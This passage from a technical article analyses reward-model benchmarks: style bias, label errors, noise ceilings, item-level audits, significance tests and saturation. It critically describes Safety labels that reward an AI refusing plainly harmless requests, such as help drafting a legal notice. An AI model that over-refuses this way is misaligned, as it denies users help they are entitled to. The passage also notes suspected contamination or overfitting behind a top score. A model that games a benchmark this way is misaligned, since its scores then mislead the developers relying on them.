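| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| *A judge that always prefers the more elaborate style* | *100* | *50* | *0* | *50* |

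Liu, Yao and colleagues emphasize that the leading model's accuracy on hard comparisons, where the correct answer is plainer than the wrong one, is 46.6 percent, which is worse than guessing. That score reflects both some ability to find mistakes and a strong preference for elaborate answers. On normal comparisons, where the two answers share a style, the model was right 74.7 percent of the time. The 42-point gap between its easy and hard accuracy measures the preference. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model scored by its implicit reward, prefers plainer answers and does better on hard comparisons than on easy ones.

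The next table compares the Skywork model's results with its RewardBench scores. The RewardBench Reasoning score weights code and math equally, so the code score can be calculated from the model's 96.2 in Reasoning and 96.9 in PRM Math.

| Subject | RewardBench | RM-Bench, average | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 | 69.5 | – |
| Math | 96.9 | 60.6 | 28.4 |
| Code | 95.5 | 54.5 | 30.7 |
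| Safety | 90.6 | 95.7 | – |

A judge that scored 96.2 in Reasoning chose the wrong solution in about seven out of ten hard comparisons. Misleading style accounts for much of this but not all, because the model averaged only about 66 percent on the easy and normal code comparisons, where style was not misleading.

The code result is harder to explain by a cue like the box. The bug is often the only difference between two HumanEvalPack programs, which should make it easier to find and perhaps also makes the faulty program look odd. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote the two programs separately, so they can differ in many ways unrelated to correctness. The high RewardBench score may reflect a real ability to notice a small error in otherwise identical programs that does not carry over to choosing between two independent ones.

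On safety, the Skywork model scored higher on RM-Bench than on RewardBench, even though the style of the answers varied. RM-Bench still contrasts refusing with complying, so this score does not measure how well the model judges answers that comply partly or refuse for a bad reason.

Liu, Yao and colleagues compared reward models' benchmark scores with the performance of chat models trained using them on math, code and safety tasks. Across four reward models, the correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench. Neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and 0.51), and with only four reward models, the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

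### RM-Bench scores after 2024

The low scores did not last. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers reported 82.4 for a reward model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference, a newer collection of human comparisons. That July, Skywork reported 96.0 for its experimental 40M model, which scored 97.8 on RewardBench. In June 2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects benchmark results, still listed 96 as the top score.

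With an average of 96.0, the 40M model can have only a weak preference for elaborate answers. Even if its easy and normal results are perfect, its hard accuracy must be at least 88 percent, compared with 46.6 for Skywork's first 8B model. The version trained without the swapped pairs averaged 92.8, so its hard accuracy must be at least 78 percent. Both models have the same base as the 2024 model, so the earlier weakness came from its training data, not its size.

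It is less clear what the models learned from the newer data. RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown, and a model can learn to discount these without getting better at finding mistakes. But that alone would not raise accuracy on the normal comparisons from 74.7 percent to the 78 or more that an average of 92.8 requires. The models must also have become better at recognizing correct answers, or have seen similar answers in training. Zhilin Wang's doubts about the 40M model's JudgeBench results apply here too, because the math and code problems in RM-Bench come from widely copied public collections.

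## Sorting the remaining errors: wrong labels, ambiguous pairs or weak judges (2025 and 2026)

Surface cues help judges get some pairs right that they might otherwise get wrong. The best judges now get few pairs wrong. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, NVIDIA's model with an average of 94.1, got about 9 pairs wrong in Chat, 65 in Chat Hard and 36 in Safety. It got between 17 and 37 wrong in Reasoning, depending on the mix of math and code errors, because a math error lowers the score about twice as much as a code error. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, with an average of 95.1, appears to be the highest-scoring model with public category scores.

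| Category | NVIDIA's model, errors | Share of its lost points | INF-ORM, errors | Share of its lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 9 | 11% | 12 | 17% |
| Chat Hard | 65 | 61% | 41 | 46% |
| Safety | 36 | 21% | 47 | 32% |
| Reasoning | 17 to 37 | 8% | 8 to 18 | 5% |

Chat Hard accounts for about 60 percent of the points that NVIDIA's model lost, but less than half of those that INF-ORM lost. INF-ORM got more pairs wrong in Safety than in Chat Hard. Liu and colleagues' experimental model, which scored 97.8, has no category scores, but it lost only 8.8 percentage points across all four categories combined, less than the 14.3 that NVIDIA's model lost in Chat Hard alone.

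A judge can be marked wrong on a pair because the label is wrong, because neither answer is clearly better, or because the judge made a mistake. A better judge could correct only the third kind of error.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and a judge picks the truly better answer with probability $a$, whether or not the label is right. The judge then matches the label in two situations: when it is right about a correctly labeled pair, and when it is wrong about a mislabeled one. Its score is

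$$s = a(1-e) + (1-a)e$$

A perfect judge, with $a = 1$, scores $1-e$. This is the noise ceiling. Solving for $a$ gives the true accuracy behind an observed score:

$$a = \frac{s-e}{1-2e}$$

| Share of wrong labels | True accuracy behind 95.1 | True accuracy behind 97.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.1 | 97.8 |
| 1% | 96.0 | 98.8 |
| 2% | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| 3% | 98.0 | 100.9 |
| 5% | 100.1 | 103.1 |

If 3 percent of the labels are wrong, a judge that scores 95.1 is right 98 percent of the time, and a score of 97.8 would require an impossible true accuracy of 100.9 percent. So either no more than 2.2 percent of the labels are wrong, or the judge reproduces some of the labels' errors. The second possibility is quite likely, and it breaks the formula's assumption that the judge's mistakes are independent of the labels' mistakes. For example, if a label is wrong because someone preferred the longer answer,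 a judge with the same preference will agree with it.

The table simplifies by applying one error rate to all of RewardBench. If 10 percent of the labels in Chat and Chat Hard were wrong and all the others were right, 81 of the 2,985 pairs would be mislabeled, or 2.7 percent, which suggests a ceiling of 97.3. But the final score is the mean of four category scores, so a perfect judge would get 90 in Chat and Chat Hard and 100 in the other two categories, for an average of 95. The pooled rate is misleading because Reasoning contains nearly half of all pairs but counts for only a quarter of the final score. Calculating a ceiling for each category and then averaging the ceilings is therefore safer.

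### How to tell the three kinds of error apart

Several checks can help to sort the errors, but none of them settles every case.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Listing the pairs that most strong judges miss | Which pairs to examine first | Whether the label is wrong or the pair is hard |
| Having several people relabel pairs without seeing the label | A unanimous vote against the label suggests an error, and a split vote suggests an ambiguous pair | Mistakes that people share, especially in code and math |
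| Running the code | Whether each program passes the tests | Bugs that the tests miss, and vague prompts |
| Solving the math problem | Whether each final answer is right | Which solution is better when both answers are right |
| Swapping the order of the answers | Whether a generative judge has a stable preference | Whether an unstable verdict comes from a close pair or a weak judge |

Anyone can do the first check, because Lambert and colleagues released each model's score for each answer. AIMS, a Stanford research group, offers a second collection on its *RewardBench* page, with the verdicts of 118 models on 2,733 pairs. AIMS counts a tie as half a win and marks the benchmark as saturated. It does not explain why it has 252 fewer pairs than the official 2,985, but it may have dropped duplicates or pairs with incomplete results.

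Results for single items can reveal suspicious questions that an average would hide. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives examples from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On one question, models' success had a correlation of 0.84 with their success on the rest of the test. On two others, the correlation was near zero or negative, because some models that did well elsewhere did worse there. Questions with such low correlations are worth rechecking, though the correlation cannot show whether the answer key is wrong.

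The best human check of RewardBench's labels supports them. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) took 50 of the pairs that its ten best reward models most often got wrong. Senior PhD students in natural language processing labeled each pair three times, and the majority vote agreed with RewardBench on 49 of the 50 (98 percent). If that rate held for all remaining errors, nearly all of them would come from weak judges.

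Fifty pairs are too few to support that conclusion. With one wrong label among them, the true share of wrong labels could be as high as 11 percent. A two-to-one vote also counts as agreement, so an ambiguous pair can pass the check. The ten models were the best of a set that researchers trained to compare 40 base models, not the leaders of the public leaderboard. Those leaders may correctly judge many of the pairs that the ten models missed.

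Ai2's checking is harder to evaluate. Lambert and colleagues say that humans verified all the chosen and rejected answers, but a person who is shown a doubtful label may be more likely to accept it than someone labeling the pair from scratch would be to choose it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) criticizes earlier benchmarks for combining a language model's labels with manual checks by individuals, because both the model and the individuals can introduce their own preferences, but it gives no error rate for RewardBench.

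Language models can relabel thousands of pairs, but they differ in how readily they mark a label as wrong. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in the test set of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, one of the older collections whose noise RewardBench was meant to avoid. An automatic method flagged 450 suspicious pairs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 of them as errors. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38, so the number of wrong labels varies fivefold depending on how much agreement is required.

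Swapping the order of the answers works only for generative judges, because a reward model scores each answer separately. Order may affect people too. In the comparisons Wang and colleagues collected for NVIDIA, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. Wang and colleagues suspected a bias towards the answer read last, though stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

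### An audit with 114 models

No published audit gives the share of RewardBench's labels that are wrong. The closest is a list of suspected label errors in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026). They collected verdicts from 114 models, six of them reward models, on about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench.

Item response theory comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions from the same set of answers. In Land and Bikel's version, the probability that model $m$ agrees with the label of pair $i$ is

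$$P_{im} = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(k_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the difficulty of the pair, and $k_i$ sets how sharply agreement changes with ability. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, so very weak models agree with the label at a rate of $c_i$ and very strong ones at a rate of $d_i$.

$d_i$ should be close to 1 on a correctly labeled pair, because the strongest models should nearly always pick the chosen answer. If the label is wrong, stronger models should agree with it less often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each pair's verdicts twice, first with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the pair if the second curve fits better.

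Suppose that 60 percent of the weakest models agree with a label, compared with 40 percent of mid-level models and 5 percent of the strongest. The method flags the pair because agreement falls as models get stronger. If the pair were merely difficult, agreement would rise among the strongest models.

To test the method, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read strong models' arguments for both sides and then classify each label as correct, wrong or a matter of taste. Excluding matters of taste, GPT-5.4 judged 95 percent of the labels on the 200 most suspicious items to be wrong. Of all 874 flagged items, it classed 81 percent as wrong or a matter of taste.

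Simply ranking items by how many of the ten best models miss them did almost as well, with 91.5 percent compared with 95. The curve fitting therefore matters less than having item-level verdicts from strong models.

GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the other strong models, so its verdicts are not an independent check. Land and Bikel removed it from the panel and got practically the same ranking. This rules out the influence of GPT-5.4's own verdicts, but not of mistakes the models share.

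Land and Bikel also tested the method on 165 science questions from GPQA Diamond whose answers experts had confirmed, and it flagged six. On such questions, weak models seem to guess, while stronger ones settle on the same plausible wrong answer. A flag can therefore mean that a pair is hard, and they describe their list as a queue for review.

The next table gives the results for RewardBench. Land and Bikel reviewed the strongest flags by hand, and the fourth column counts these.

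| Category | Pairs tested | Flagged | Strongest flags | Share flagged | Ceiling if every flag is a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 280 | 26 | 15 | 9.3% | 90.7 |
| Chat Hard | 443 | 41 | 29 | 9.3% | 90.7 |
| Safety | 583 | 15 | 8 | 2.6% | 97.4 |
| Reasoning | 1,346 | 4 | 2 | 0.3% | 99.7 |
| Total or average | 2,652 | 86 | 54 | 3.2% | 94.6 |

Land and Bikel report higher flag rates, such as 13 percent in Chat, because they leave out pairs on which all generative models agreed. The pooled rate of 3.2 percent would suggest a ceiling of 96.8, but averaging the four categories lowers it to 94.6. Counting only the strongest flags raises it to 96.6.

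Their sample has fewer pairs overall than the official benchmark but more in MT Bench Hard (45 rather than 37). Some of its pairs probably come from the larger candidate pool that Ai2 filtered before release. If so, a few of the flags may concern pairs that Ai2 had already rejected.

All 15 of the strongest Chat flags are in the AlpacaEval sets, where the stronger model's answer was initially labeled as chosen. One prompt asks the model to speak as a climber on the summit of Mount Everest. The chosen answer begins by saying that an AI has no emotions, while the rejected one speaks as the climber. Another prompt asks for a brief description of period dramas. Both answers are correct, and the rejected one is shorter. Land and Bikel count the first label as wrong and the second as a matter of taste.

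In Chat Hard, Land and Bikel give strong flags to 8 of the 45 pairs in MT Bench Hard (18 percent), compared with 4.0 to 6.7 percent in the LLMBar sets. The MT Bench Hard rate is expected given GPT-4's close scores. One chosen answer about business etiquette in Japan states that people there expect women to take the lead in meetings, the reverse of the usual norm. The LLMBar rates are close to the 3 to 6 percent of lost pairs implied by disagreements between its experts.

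Only one pair in Land and Bikel's version of RewardBench, also from Chat Hard, has a label that none of the generative models matched. The prompt asks for a summary of the state of the Earth in terms of human impact. The chosen answer is a vague overview, and the rejected one lists five specific kinds of damage. Land and Bikel judged the label wrong.

### Code and math

The labels in Reasoning have firmer support, and few strong judges disagree with them. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025), a simple GPT-4o judge scored above 97 percent on HumanEvalPack in every programming language. It therefore made at most 5 errors in each language's 164 pairs, or 30 in all.

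Findeis and colleagues also gave judges tools. In their system, a language model decides whether web search, code execution or a math checker would help evaluate an answer. The system runs the selected tools on both answers, and the language model uses the results to pick the better one. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge.

On HumanEvalPack, the tools lowered judges' agreement with the labels by up to 9 points. A 9-point drop across all 984 code pairs would mean nearly 90 more disagreements. The system relied on a language model to write tests and interpret their results, and Findeis and colleagues suspect that this added noise to verdicts that were almost all correct already. The extra disagreements are therefore not good evidence of label errors.

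The same tools helped on harder code. Findeis and colleagues built pairs from competition problems in which GPT-4 wrote the incorrect program. GPT-4o with a detailed judging prompt picked the correct program only 38 percent of the time without the tools and 72 percent with them. Running the programs corrected many of the errors, so they came largely from the judge.

Rerunning the original tests would add little for HumanEvalPack, because the labels are based on those tests. An independent check would need new tests and a clear specification. A code example that Land and Bikel reviewed by hand shows why the specification matters. The prompt asks for a Rust function that averages all the integers from $n$ to $m$ and rounds the result to the nearest integer. The chosen program computes `(m + n) / 2`, which rounds down, and the rejected one computes `(m + n + 1) / 2`, which rounds halves up.

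Land and Bikel call the label wrong because the chosen program rounds down whenever $m+n$ is odd. But the average is then exactly halfway between two integers, and the instruction to round to the nearest integer does not require rounding up, although that is common. This pair looks ambiguous rather than mislabeled, unless an example in the prompt shows how to round halves.

In three other code pairs, the models' most common verdict was a tie or invalid. One of these prompts is faulty because the function must return `None` if a list has no second-smallest number, yet it can return only an integer. Both programs return a stand-in number instead.

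GPT-4o scored above 90 percent on PRM Math in Findeis and colleagues' setup, which leaves fewer than 45 errors. *AceMath* reports 72.5 percent for the May 2024 version. Both used the same labels, so nearly 80 of the errors in the lower result must come from the model version or the way the researchers ran it. For example, a more detailed prompt raised GPT-4o's agreement with the labels from 63 to 78 percent on pairs that differ in factual accuracy.

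Another result suggests that most math errors are real mistakes by the judges. Findeis and colleagues collected 116 grade-school problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, looked up publicly reported errors and worked through the other problems by hand. They found only two wrong reference answers, fewer than 2 percent, even though the problems were chosen because a strong model had missed them.

They also paired each correct solution in RewardMATH with one of its nine wrong ones. GPT-4o picked the correct solution 75.4 percent of the time with a simple prompt and 92.8 percent with the tools. Calculation could not have corrected these errors if wrong labels had caused them.

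PRM Math does contain some doubtful pairs. In one that Land and Bikel reviewed, the task is to find all integer roots of

$$x^4 + 5x^3 + 9x^2 - x - 14 = 0$$

Both solutions reach the correct answers, −2 and 1. The chosen solution is short and the rejected one works through every step, so preferring one over the other is a matter of taste. Checking the final answers would reveal this pair at once, but nobody seems to have published such a check for all 447 pairs.

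### Disputed refusals in Safety

A Safety label depends on a policy about which requests a chatbot should refuse, so no one can check it by running a test or calculating an answer. Most of the category is not controversial. In 185 of the 583 Safety pairs that Land and Bikel examined, all the generative models picked the same answer, usually the labeled one.

In all the pairs whose labels were judged wrong, the chosen answer refuses a plainly harmless request. In one, a user in a dispute with a neighbor over a shared fence wants help with a legal notice. The chosen answer declines and recommends a lawyer. The rejected answer provides a template, explains that it is not legal advice, and also recommends a lawyer. A judge that prefers the template is marked wrong, though many users would prefer it too.

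Other flagged pairs are borderline cases where careful people could choose either to refuse or to help. Asking more people would show how divided opinion is, but it would not establish a correct answer. If a developer's policy is less cautious than RewardBench's, a judge that applies the developer's policy consistently may still be marked wrong on these pairs.

A judge can also err by applying the wrong standard. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 pairs from Chat, Chat Hard and Safety that their tool-using judge got wrong. The judge was also wrong without tools on 18 of them, and 6 of those 18 involved prompts for which the labels favor refusal. The judge sometimes fact-checked the two answers and picked the more accurate one, even though the label favored the answer that refused.

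That verdict would be hard to defend when the accurate answer explains how to do something dangerous, but an instruction might be enough to correct it. Land and Bikel's prompt for generative judges includes a rule to put safety first if the request is harmful and helpfulness first if it is not. A reward model gets no such instruction and has to learn the policy from its training pairs. Some of the 36 Safety errors by NVIDIA's model and the 47 by INF-ORM may therefore reflect training data with a different line between acceptable and dangerous requests.

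### How much of the error the disputed labels explain

FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 made only two errors in Chat, although no judge could expect to score above 90.7 there if every flagged label were wrong and judges made independent mistakes. Assuming that the 15 strongest Chat flags all concern pairs in the official set, FsfairX agreed with at least 13 of those labels. It may have shared the preference for longer, more polished answers that produced some of them. A judge with the same biases as the labels can therefore score above the noise ceiling.

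Land and Bikel measured this kind of agreement across RewardBench and three similar benchmarks. Most reward models agreed with about 38 percent of the flagged labels. If the labels were wrong and the mistakes were independent, a judge with a true accuracy of 95 percent would agree with only 5 percent of them. Part of the difference is harmless, because some flagged pairs are matters of taste, on which a judge might agree with the label about half the time.

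Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78 percent. The name could refer either to the model that scored 96.4 on RewardBench or to the experimental one at 97.8. The noise formula can allow for such agreement. If $q$ is the share of wrong labels that a judge agrees with, its score is

$$s = a(1-e) + qe$$

With 3 percent wrong labels and $q = 0.78$, a score of 97.8 corresponds to a true accuracy of 98.4 percent. The score is then possible, but more than two of its points come from agreeing with wrong labels. This calculation is an illustration, because RewardBench supplied only 54 of the roughly 500 strongest flags in the four benchmarks, and most of the others came from RM-Bench. Land and Bikel regard the high agreement as a reason to look for contamination or overfitting, not as proof of either.

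The figure for ordinary reward models allows a rough estimate of how many errors the disputed labels explain. Scaled up to the official size of each category, the flags would cover about 33 pairs in Chat, 42 in Chat Hard, 19 in Safety and 4 in Reasoning. A reward model that disagrees with 62 percent of these labels would be marked wrong on about 26 of the flagged pairs in Chat Hard and 12 in Safety. In Chat the number would be 20, which is more than the total Chat errors of either NVIDIA's model or INF-ORM, so the estimate below attributes all of their Chat errors to disputed labels.

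| Model | Points lost | Points lost to disputed labels | Other errors in Chat Hard | Other errors in Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's model (94.1) | 5.9 | about 2.5 | 39 | 24 |
| INF-ORM (95.1) | 4.9 | about 2.7 | 15 | 35 |

On this estimate, disputed labels explain about two fifths of the points that NVIDIA's model lost and a little over half of those that INF-ORM lost. The judges' own share of the errors could be larger, because about a fifth of the flags across all the benchmarks were false alarms, or smaller, because GPT-5.4 also classed 3 percent of the unflagged items as wrong or a matter of taste. Most of INF-ORM's errors outside the disputed pairs are in Safety, where a difference in refusal policy can look the same as a mistake.

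## What a ceiling hides when two judges are compared

Disputed labels limit how high a judge can score. They also make it harder to compare two good judges, as does the limited number of pairs. In October 2024, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward led RewardBench with 94.1, and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B followed with 93.8. Whether this 0.3-point gap shows that the first is the better judge depends on how many pairs it represents and how much it would change with other pairs of the same kind.

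### What one pair is worth

The final score is the mean of four category scores, so a pair in a category of $n$ pairs is worth $100/(4n)$ points. Within Reasoning, Lambert and colleagues weight math and code equally, so a pair in either one is worth $100/(8n)$ points, where $n$ is the number of pairs in that subset.

| Part of the test | Pairs | Points per pair | Pairs that make up 0.3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
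| Chat | 358 | 0.070 | 4.3 |
| Chat Hard | 456 | 0.055 | 5.5 |
| Safety | 740 | 0.034 | 8.9 |
| Math | 447 | 0.028 | 10.7 |
| Code | 984 | 0.013 | 23.6 |

NVIDIA's model would have fallen behind Skywork's with five more errors in Chat, but it could have made 23 more errors in code without falling behind. This weighting is unfortunate because the pairs in Chat and Chat Hard, which count most, also had the least reliable labels in Land and Bikel's audit.

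### The standard error of the average

A different set of 2,985 pairs, built to the same plan, would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference. A judge with accuracy $p$ on $n$ pairs has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$, and the weights of the final score turn this into

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{16}\left[\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{358}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{456}+\frac{p_3(1-p_3)}{740}+\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{447}+\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{984}\right)\right]$$

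where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the accuracies in Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, and $p_m$ and $p_k$ those in math and code. For its own model, NVIDIA's team gives a single Reasoning score of 98.1, which stands in for both math and code below.

| Category | NVIDIA's model | Standard error | Share of the average's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5 | 0.83 | 16% |
| Chat Hard | 85.7 | 1.64 | 65% |
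| Safety | 95.1 | 0.79 | 15% |
| Reasoning | 98.1 | 0.39 | 4% |
| Average | 94.1 | 0.51 | 100% |

Chat Hard supplies nearly two thirds of the uncertainty, because it is small and the judge makes most of its errors there. Skywork's model has different category scores but the same standard error, 0.51. If the two had taken separate tests, the standard error of the difference between them would be

$$\sqrt{0.51^2+0.51^2} = 0.72$$

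The lead of 0.3 is less than half of this standard error. By the usual 95 percent convention, chance is an unlikely explanation only when a lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors, here about 1.4 points. The record rose from 93.8 to 95.1 in late 2024 in steps well below 1.4 points, but the later step to 97.8 exceeds that threshold. Chance in the draw of pairs would also not easily produce the gap between 97.8 and the closest Skywork model's 96.4, but a standard error can't rule out the suspected contamination.

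The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but the code pairs are not, since HumanEvalPack repeats the same 164 problems in six languages. Treating the code pairs as only 164 pairs barely changes the standard error, which rises from 0.51 to 0.52.

NVIDIA's model did score higher on the 2,985 pairs that both models were tested on. But developers use the score to predict how a reward model will rank answers outside the test, so it matters which pairs the test happened to include.

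### Comparing two judges on the same pairs

Because both judges see the same pairs, a sharper comparison is possible. A pair that both get right, or both get wrong, says nothing about which judge is better. McNemar's test therefore drops these pairs and looks only at the ones where exactly one judge agrees with the label. If judge A wins $b$ of them and judge B wins $c$, and the two are equally good, each such pair is like a coin toss. The test statistic is

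$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 counts as significant at the 95 percent level.

The test is more powerful when two judges fail on mostly the same hard pairs, because they then disagree rarely and a small difference is easier to detect. Published averages do not give $b$ and $c$, but they limit them. In Chat Hard, Skywork's model made 39 errors and NVIDIA's made 65, so they disagreed on between 26 and 104 pairs. The same reasoning, applied to every category, gives a standard error for the difference in averages of 0.37 points if the judges share as many errors as possible and 0.75 if they share none. A lead of 0.3 points is smaller than even the lower figure, so it could easily be due to chance.

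The individual categories look very different. The last column below assumes no shared errors, which makes the statistic as small as it can be.

| Category | Better model | Lead in pairs | Smallest possible statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | NVIDIA | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chat Hard | Skywork | 26 | 6.5 |
| Safety | NVIDIA | 24 | 6.0 |

So Skywork's lead in Chat Hard and NVIDIA's lead in Safety are both significant, however much their errors overlap. NVIDIA's two-point lead in Reasoning is also significant, at 2.5 standard errors or more. The models differ measurably in what they get right, but the differences happen to cancel in the average. A developer who cares mostly about refusals has a reason to prefer NVIDIA's model that the ranking by average doesn't show.

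Near the ceiling, the paired test runs short of material. Suppose two judges each get 3 percent of the 2,985 pairs wrong and share half of their errors. They disagree on about 90 pairs. At an error rate of 1 percent, about 30 disagreements remain. The fewer there are, the more one-sided they have to be:

| Pairs on which the judges disagree | Narrowest significant split | Winner's share |
|---|---|---|
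| 10 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 75% |
| 50 | 33 to 17 | 66% |
| 100 | 61 to 39 | 61% |
| 200 | 115 to 85 | 58% |

(These splits come from the exact version of the test, which is slightly stricter than the formula above.)

Wrong labels distort a comparison between two judges more than they distort a single score. When the judges disagree on a mislabeled pair, the one that picks the better answer loses. Suppose two judges disagree on 40 pairs, half of them mislabeled, and one judge is right three times as often as the other. The better judge wins the correctly labeled pairs 15 to 5 and loses the mislabeled ones 5 to 15. The total is 20 to 20, so the test finds no difference. Half is a high share for most comparisons, but perhaps not for the strongest judges, since disputed labels may account for about half of the points that INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B lost.

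### A saturation index

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a single number for how far a benchmark has lost the power to separate its best models. They take the top score $s_1$ and the fifth-best score $s_5$ and estimate the uncertainty of the difference:

$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n_{\text{eff}}}+\frac{s_5(1-s_5)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = n^{0.5}$$

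The spread divided by this uncertainty is $R$, and the index is

$$R = \frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}_\Delta}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

$S$ is 1 when the five models are tied and approaches 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call $S$ high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9.

The five best RewardBench scores that NVIDIA's team listed on 1 October 2024 were 94.1, 93.8, 93.5, 93.3 and 92.7. With $n = 2985$, the effective size is 54.6, and

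$$\text{SE}_\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{0.941 \times 0.059 + 0.927 \times 0.073}{54.6}} = 0.0475, \qquad R = \frac{0.014}{0.0475} = 0.295, \qquad S = 0.92$$

By this measure RewardBench was very highly saturated about six months after its release.

The result depends heavily on the exponent of 0.5, which reduces 2,985 pairs to an effective 55. Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. The choice is reasonable for comparing benchmarks with one another, but it gives a poor estimate of the uncertainty in any one of them. Here it puts the standard error of the difference at 4.7 points. With an exponent of 1, which uses the full number of pairs, $R$ is 2.18 and $S$ falls to 0.009, in the lowest of their five bins.

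Akhtar and colleagues report the same sensitivity across their 60 benchmarks. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 1 largely preserves the benchmarks' ranking (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18 percent of them stay in the same bin. An index of 0.92 is therefore useful mainly for comparison with the indices of other benchmarks.

For RewardBench alone, the standard error derived from the category scores is more useful. The first and fifth models are 1.4 points apart, and the standard error of that difference is 0.75 if their errors are independent. The gap is therefore 1.86 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. So in October 2024, RewardBench scores could almost separate first place from fifth, but not neighboring models.

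The index is also very sensitive to a single exceptional score. If the leader had scored 97.8 while the fifth model stayed at 92.7, $S$ would drop from 0.92 to 0.20, even though the other models would be just as close together. A contaminated model at the top could therefore make a saturated benchmark look as if it still separated models well.

A benchmark can also have a high index when models have not mastered the task. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so their formula would also rate a benchmark as saturated if five models tied at 60 percent. They call this stagnation and reserve "saturation" for ties near the maximum score. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the index to writing benchmarks and found that most were highly saturated even though their top scores were well below the maximum.

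Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Age and a small test set were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, since more items mean a smaller standard error and a lower index. Keeping test items private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private items.

### When the same judge scores differently

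The standard error accounts for the choice of pairs but not for variation between repeated runs of the same judge on the same pairs.

A reward model's score is not quite deterministic in practice. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes how the benchmark's maintainers investigated a complaint that scores changed with batch size, the number of answers the software processes at once. They ran a strong, correctly implemented reward model on 985 prompts from UltraFeedback. It agreed with the labels on 76.4 percent with one answer at a time, 77.1 percent with batches of 5 and 77.6 percent with batches of 20. The highest and lowest totals differ by 11 pairs, though only the batch size changed.

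Rounding in 16-bit arithmetic is one likely cause, because it can reverse the order of two answers whose scores are nearly equal. The maintainers found that higher precision reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Other causes were bugs. Some models read the reward at a marker that ends the text, and the software sometimes cut that marker off. One older type of model gave five copies of the same text scores between −1.98 and −2.74 in a single batch. For the model in the original complaint, changing only the batch size moved accuracy from 43 to 48 percent.

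Interconnects calls an error of 1 to 3 percent unavoidable for most results of this kind. The error is probably smaller on RewardBench, because its pairs mostly have a clearer winner than UltraFeedback's, so fewer scores should be close enough to flip. But even a small error can change the ranking at the top, where five flipped Chat pairs are enough to reverse the order of NVIDIA's and Skywork's models.

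Generative judges have a larger problem with the order of the answers. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, measured it for a judge that they built at Meta on Llama 3 70B:

| Order of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Five random orders | 88.3 to 88.9 |
| Chosen answer always first | 85.5 |
| Chosen answer always second | 91.1 |

The judge favors the answer shown second, and at least 5.6 percent of its verdicts, weighted as in the score, depend on the order. RewardBench shuffles the answers, which removes most of the bias but leaves some random variation. The same judge's scores on five shuffles of the same pairs spanned 0.6 points, twice NVIDIA's lead over Skywork. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from the two fixed orders, which here gives 88.3.

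Scores also depend on how ties are counted. If a judge tied on 2 percent of the pairs in every category, counting each tie as half a win, as is done for AIMS, would give it a score one point higher than RewardBench's own rule would. The difference matters most for judges that rate each answer on a short scale.

Scores also depend on the prompt, as Findeis and colleagues' results for GPT-4o showed, and even a nominally standard evaluation can give different results. Wang, Kulikov and colleagues measured 82.2 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as a prompted judge, while NVIDIA's team listed 84.0 from the leaderboard. Nearly all of the gap comes from Safety, where the scores are 76.3 and 82.8. The cause is unclear, but the 1.8-point gap is larger than the improvements many papers report.

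A generative judge can produce several verdicts for each pair, with some randomness, and the majority verdict is used. A score based on 32 verdicts per pair measures a different procedure from a score based on one, and the 32-verdict procedure takes about 32 times as much computation.

### The Self-Taught Evaluator

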